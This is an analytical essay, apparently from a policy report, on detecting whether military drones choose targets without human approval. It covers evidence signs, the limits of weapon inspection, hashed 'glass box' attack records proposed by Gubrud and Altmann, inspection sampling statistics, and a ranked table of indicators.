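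Large orders for "AI modules" are poor evidence by themselves that targeting decisions are passing to machines. The Fourth Law sells a module for $150 and up, which Hindustan Times says adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. The module provides a target lock, so an army could buy a hundred thousand of them and still have people choose every target.

Changes in training are probably a late sign. The Cove article quotes an officer as saying that doctrine changes more slowly than the enemy does, and adds that training changes more slowly still. Front-line units may therefore use a new method for months before any school teaches it, so an unchanged course is weak evidence that people still choose the targets.

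All these signs are easier to find in countries that publish budgets and hold hearings. An observer who counted them might conclude that the United States had handed more targeting decisions to machines than Russia had, when it had only disclosed more.

### Why inspecting the weapon doesn't settle it

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) explains that a ban on machine target selection alone is much harder to verify than a ban on all armed drones. An inspector could easily check the broader ban, because weapon mounts and bomb bays are visible from outside. But to make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, an army may only have to change the software so that it no longer waits for an operator's "go" signal.

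Altmann points out that even if inspectors read a drone's software and confirm that it waits for approval, the state could upload a different version as soon as they leave. According to Hindustan Times, the American YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, has switched between two companies' autonomy software during a flight. Few states would let inspectors read the software anyway, since it could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

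Inspectors would also need to agree on what they were looking for. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

Controlling hardware does not require reading any code. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, says that efforts to detect AI misuse have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. But small drones can use cheap civilian computers like the Jetson instead of the large, scarce chips that governments can track. Neither of the two main export-control regimes that Hindustan Times examined covers the chips in these cheap computers or the autonomy software for small drones.

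Gubrud and Altmann think that large test programmes would be harder to hide, since militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing under their own control. This may be true of jets, which need test ranges and airspace, but it is less true of cheap drones in wartime. If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia has been testing its Molniyas on Zaporizhzhia, where each test looks like another attack until someone examines the wreckage.

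### Tamper-evident attack records

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered an attack. They wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. Each control station would record what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.

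The state would keep this record secret. A sealed device with a publicly known design, called a "glass box", would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of it. The device would store the hash with the time of the attack order. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes, which by themselves reveal nothing about the attack.

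A second glass box on the weapon would log when it fired. Immediately after the attack order, the control station would send its hash to the weapon, which would store it as proof that the two were in contact. For example, an order stamped 14:03:10 could have caused the weapon to fire at 14:03:18, but not at 14:03:05.

If someone later suspected that a weapon had chosen its own target, the treaty organisation would ask the state for the full record and recalculate its hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the attack. Altmann suggests waiting until the information no longer helps the enemy, probably not much longer than a year.

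The method is good at detecting later changes to a record, but a record can be false from the start. A state could show an operator old video, or have someone press a button while the software made the real choice. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Even a genuine record of an operator's hands on the controls can't show careful judgement, because it would look the same if the operator approved everything in 12 seconds. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, but a hash can't prove that a commander did so.

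The original design is also poorly suited to the drones now used in Ukraine. Lipa's Bumblebee lost its link during the dive. If the link had failed before the hash arrived, an attack on a target Lipa had chosen would have looked as if no human had ordered it. Sending the hash when the operator marks the target, before the dive begins, would solve much of this problem.

A drone that explodes on impact also destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. All the evidence would then come from equipment that the suspected state controls, so the second record would do little to verify the first.

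Unrecorded attacks are a greater problem than forged records. Suppose a state registers 10,000 attacks, and 1% of the records are visibly defective. Inspectors who check 300 records at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. But if the state also launches 500 unregistered drones, the inspectors will have no records of those attacks to check.

Attack records and forensic evidence from wreckage would be much more useful together, because inspectors could start with recovered drones and ask for the record of each attack. They would need about 60 randomly chosen wrecks to have a 95% chance of catching a state that had left 5% of its attacks unrecorded. The state might deny that a drone was its own, but mass-produced parts and serial numbers would often make that hard to believe.

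In a shorter paper, Gubrud and Altmann also combine attack records with national intelligence and inspections of factories and bases. They conclude that no state would then find cheating worth the risk. This conclusion is too confident for a war of survival, in which a government may care more about the next month than about an inquiry the following year.

Altmann expects the cost of a glass box to be negligible compared with that of the weapon, which is surely right for large aircraft. Judging by the prices given for The Fourth Law's module, the drones it fits cost roughly $750 to $1,500. If a glass box cost $50, it would add 3–7% to the price of each drone, which is affordable but might be unwelcome to an army that buys millions.

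A newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would tie each weapon's legal review to a registered version of its software. The next check would reveal any later change, and officials could then restrict or withdraw permission to use the weapon. Devices would send back records of their actions when they reconnected. The paper illustrates the scheme with a rescue drone and leaves lethal weapons for later work. An attack drone that never comes back could not reconnect to send its records, and a state could still change the software between checks. The scheme seems better suited to helping a defence ministry control its own units than to helping one state verify another's promises.

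There is also no international body to collect the hashes, and *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations in November. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Neither condition clearly holds for small drones, because hidden drone software is less frightening than hidden nuclear missiles and armies can already learn something from each other's wreckage.

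States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes of their records, so a government accused of an autonomous attack could prove its records were genuine. The governments that others suspect least are probably the most likely to volunteer. National laws could achieve part of this, for example through the records and incident reports in the Senate's defence bill.

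### Capability, trials and routine use

Targeting decisions can pass to machines in three stages. In the capability stage, a weapon can select its own targets. In the trial stage, an army lets it do so in a limited number of attacks. In the routine stage, ordinary units use machine selection without special permission. An army can stay at either of the first two stages for years.

TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a BAE Systems drone flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits, and a pilot stood by with a continuous link but did not intervene. The test shows that small onboard software can rank and attack targets, at least on a test range, but not that Sweden's army intends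 to fight this way.

Molfar argues that moving from machines that propose targets to fully autonomous attacks no longer depends on new technology. It adds that large numbers of cheap weapons can make up for a 25% error rate. This is true if the attacker counts only hits, because 100 drones with that error rate would choose 75 correct targets. But the other 25 would choose wrong targets, and buying more drones would increase that number too.

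Evidence for combat trials is weaker but comes from both sides of the front. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that, according to Beskrestnov, systems that select their own targets are in early combat testing in both Ukraine and Russia. He believes Russia used the V2U to train its software, and he called it a bad sign that a Molniya turned up with the same combination of a camera, a computer and no control antenna. If he is right about the software, his concern is reasonable, because Russia makes Molniyas in large numbers and could move quickly from trials to routine use.

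To show routine use, investigators would need to find the same search software in drones from different units over several months, preferably with orders or training material. Ukraine's tenfold increase in AI-guided strikes isn't evidence of such use, since the ministry tested terminal guidance.

A random sample of wrecks could give a rough estimate of how common machine selection was. If 10 out of 200 contained software that searched for targets and attacked them, the share among all such wrecks would probably be between 3% and 9%. But investigators mostly study drones that failed to explode, and experimental models may fail more often than proven ones. If so, the sample would exaggerate how common machine selection was.

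By December 2026, both armies had probably begun combat trials of camera-guided drones that choose their own targets, but nobody had shown that either used them routinely. A weapons specialist writing in Salon thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years.

### Ranking the signs

The ranking below is a judgement of how much each sign, if well established, should raise the estimated probability that software is choosing targets without a person.

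| Rank | Sign | Weight by itself | Stage it can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hits on objects no one had located before launch, by weapons without a link | Strong | Trials; routine use if frequent |
| 2 | Orders that allow weapons to search and attack after losing their link | Strong | Routine use, if they apply to ordinary units |
| 3 | Stored target classes | Moderate to strong | Capability |
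| 4 | Repeated attacks on one class under full jamming | Moderate | Trials or routine use |
| 5 | Senior approval of a weapon that searches for targets | Moderate | Planned trials or use |
| 6 | No control link | Moderate | Capability |
| 7 | Purchases without an abort function | Moderate | Planned routine use |
| 8 | Training in setting classes and areas | Moderate | Routine use |
| 9 | Wider target classes and search areas | Weak to moderate | Expansion of existing use |
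| 10 | No radio signals | Weak to moderate | Capability |
| 11 | More attacks without live video | Weak | Trials or routine use |
| 12 | Fewer seconds per approval | Weak | Routine use of proposals |
| 13 | Fewer refusals | Weak | Routine use of proposals |
| 14 | More targets first found by software | Weak | Routine use of proposals |
| 15 | More weapons per operator | Weak | None without the timing of attacks |

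Stored target classes would rank first if engineers could run the recovered software and see it attack after matching an object to a class, without waiting for a command. An authentic order would be better evidence of routine use than any number of wrecks, and orders rank second only because outsiders rarely see them and a leaked one may be forged.

The signs in rows 12 to 14 rank low because they occur where a person still approves each attack. An observer worried that approval has become a formality would rank them near the top. Short approval times would be the strongest evidence of this when reviewers also failed to reject targets known to be wrong. An army could let approval become a formality without removing an antenna, buying a new weapon or rewriting an order, so the wreckage would not reveal the change.
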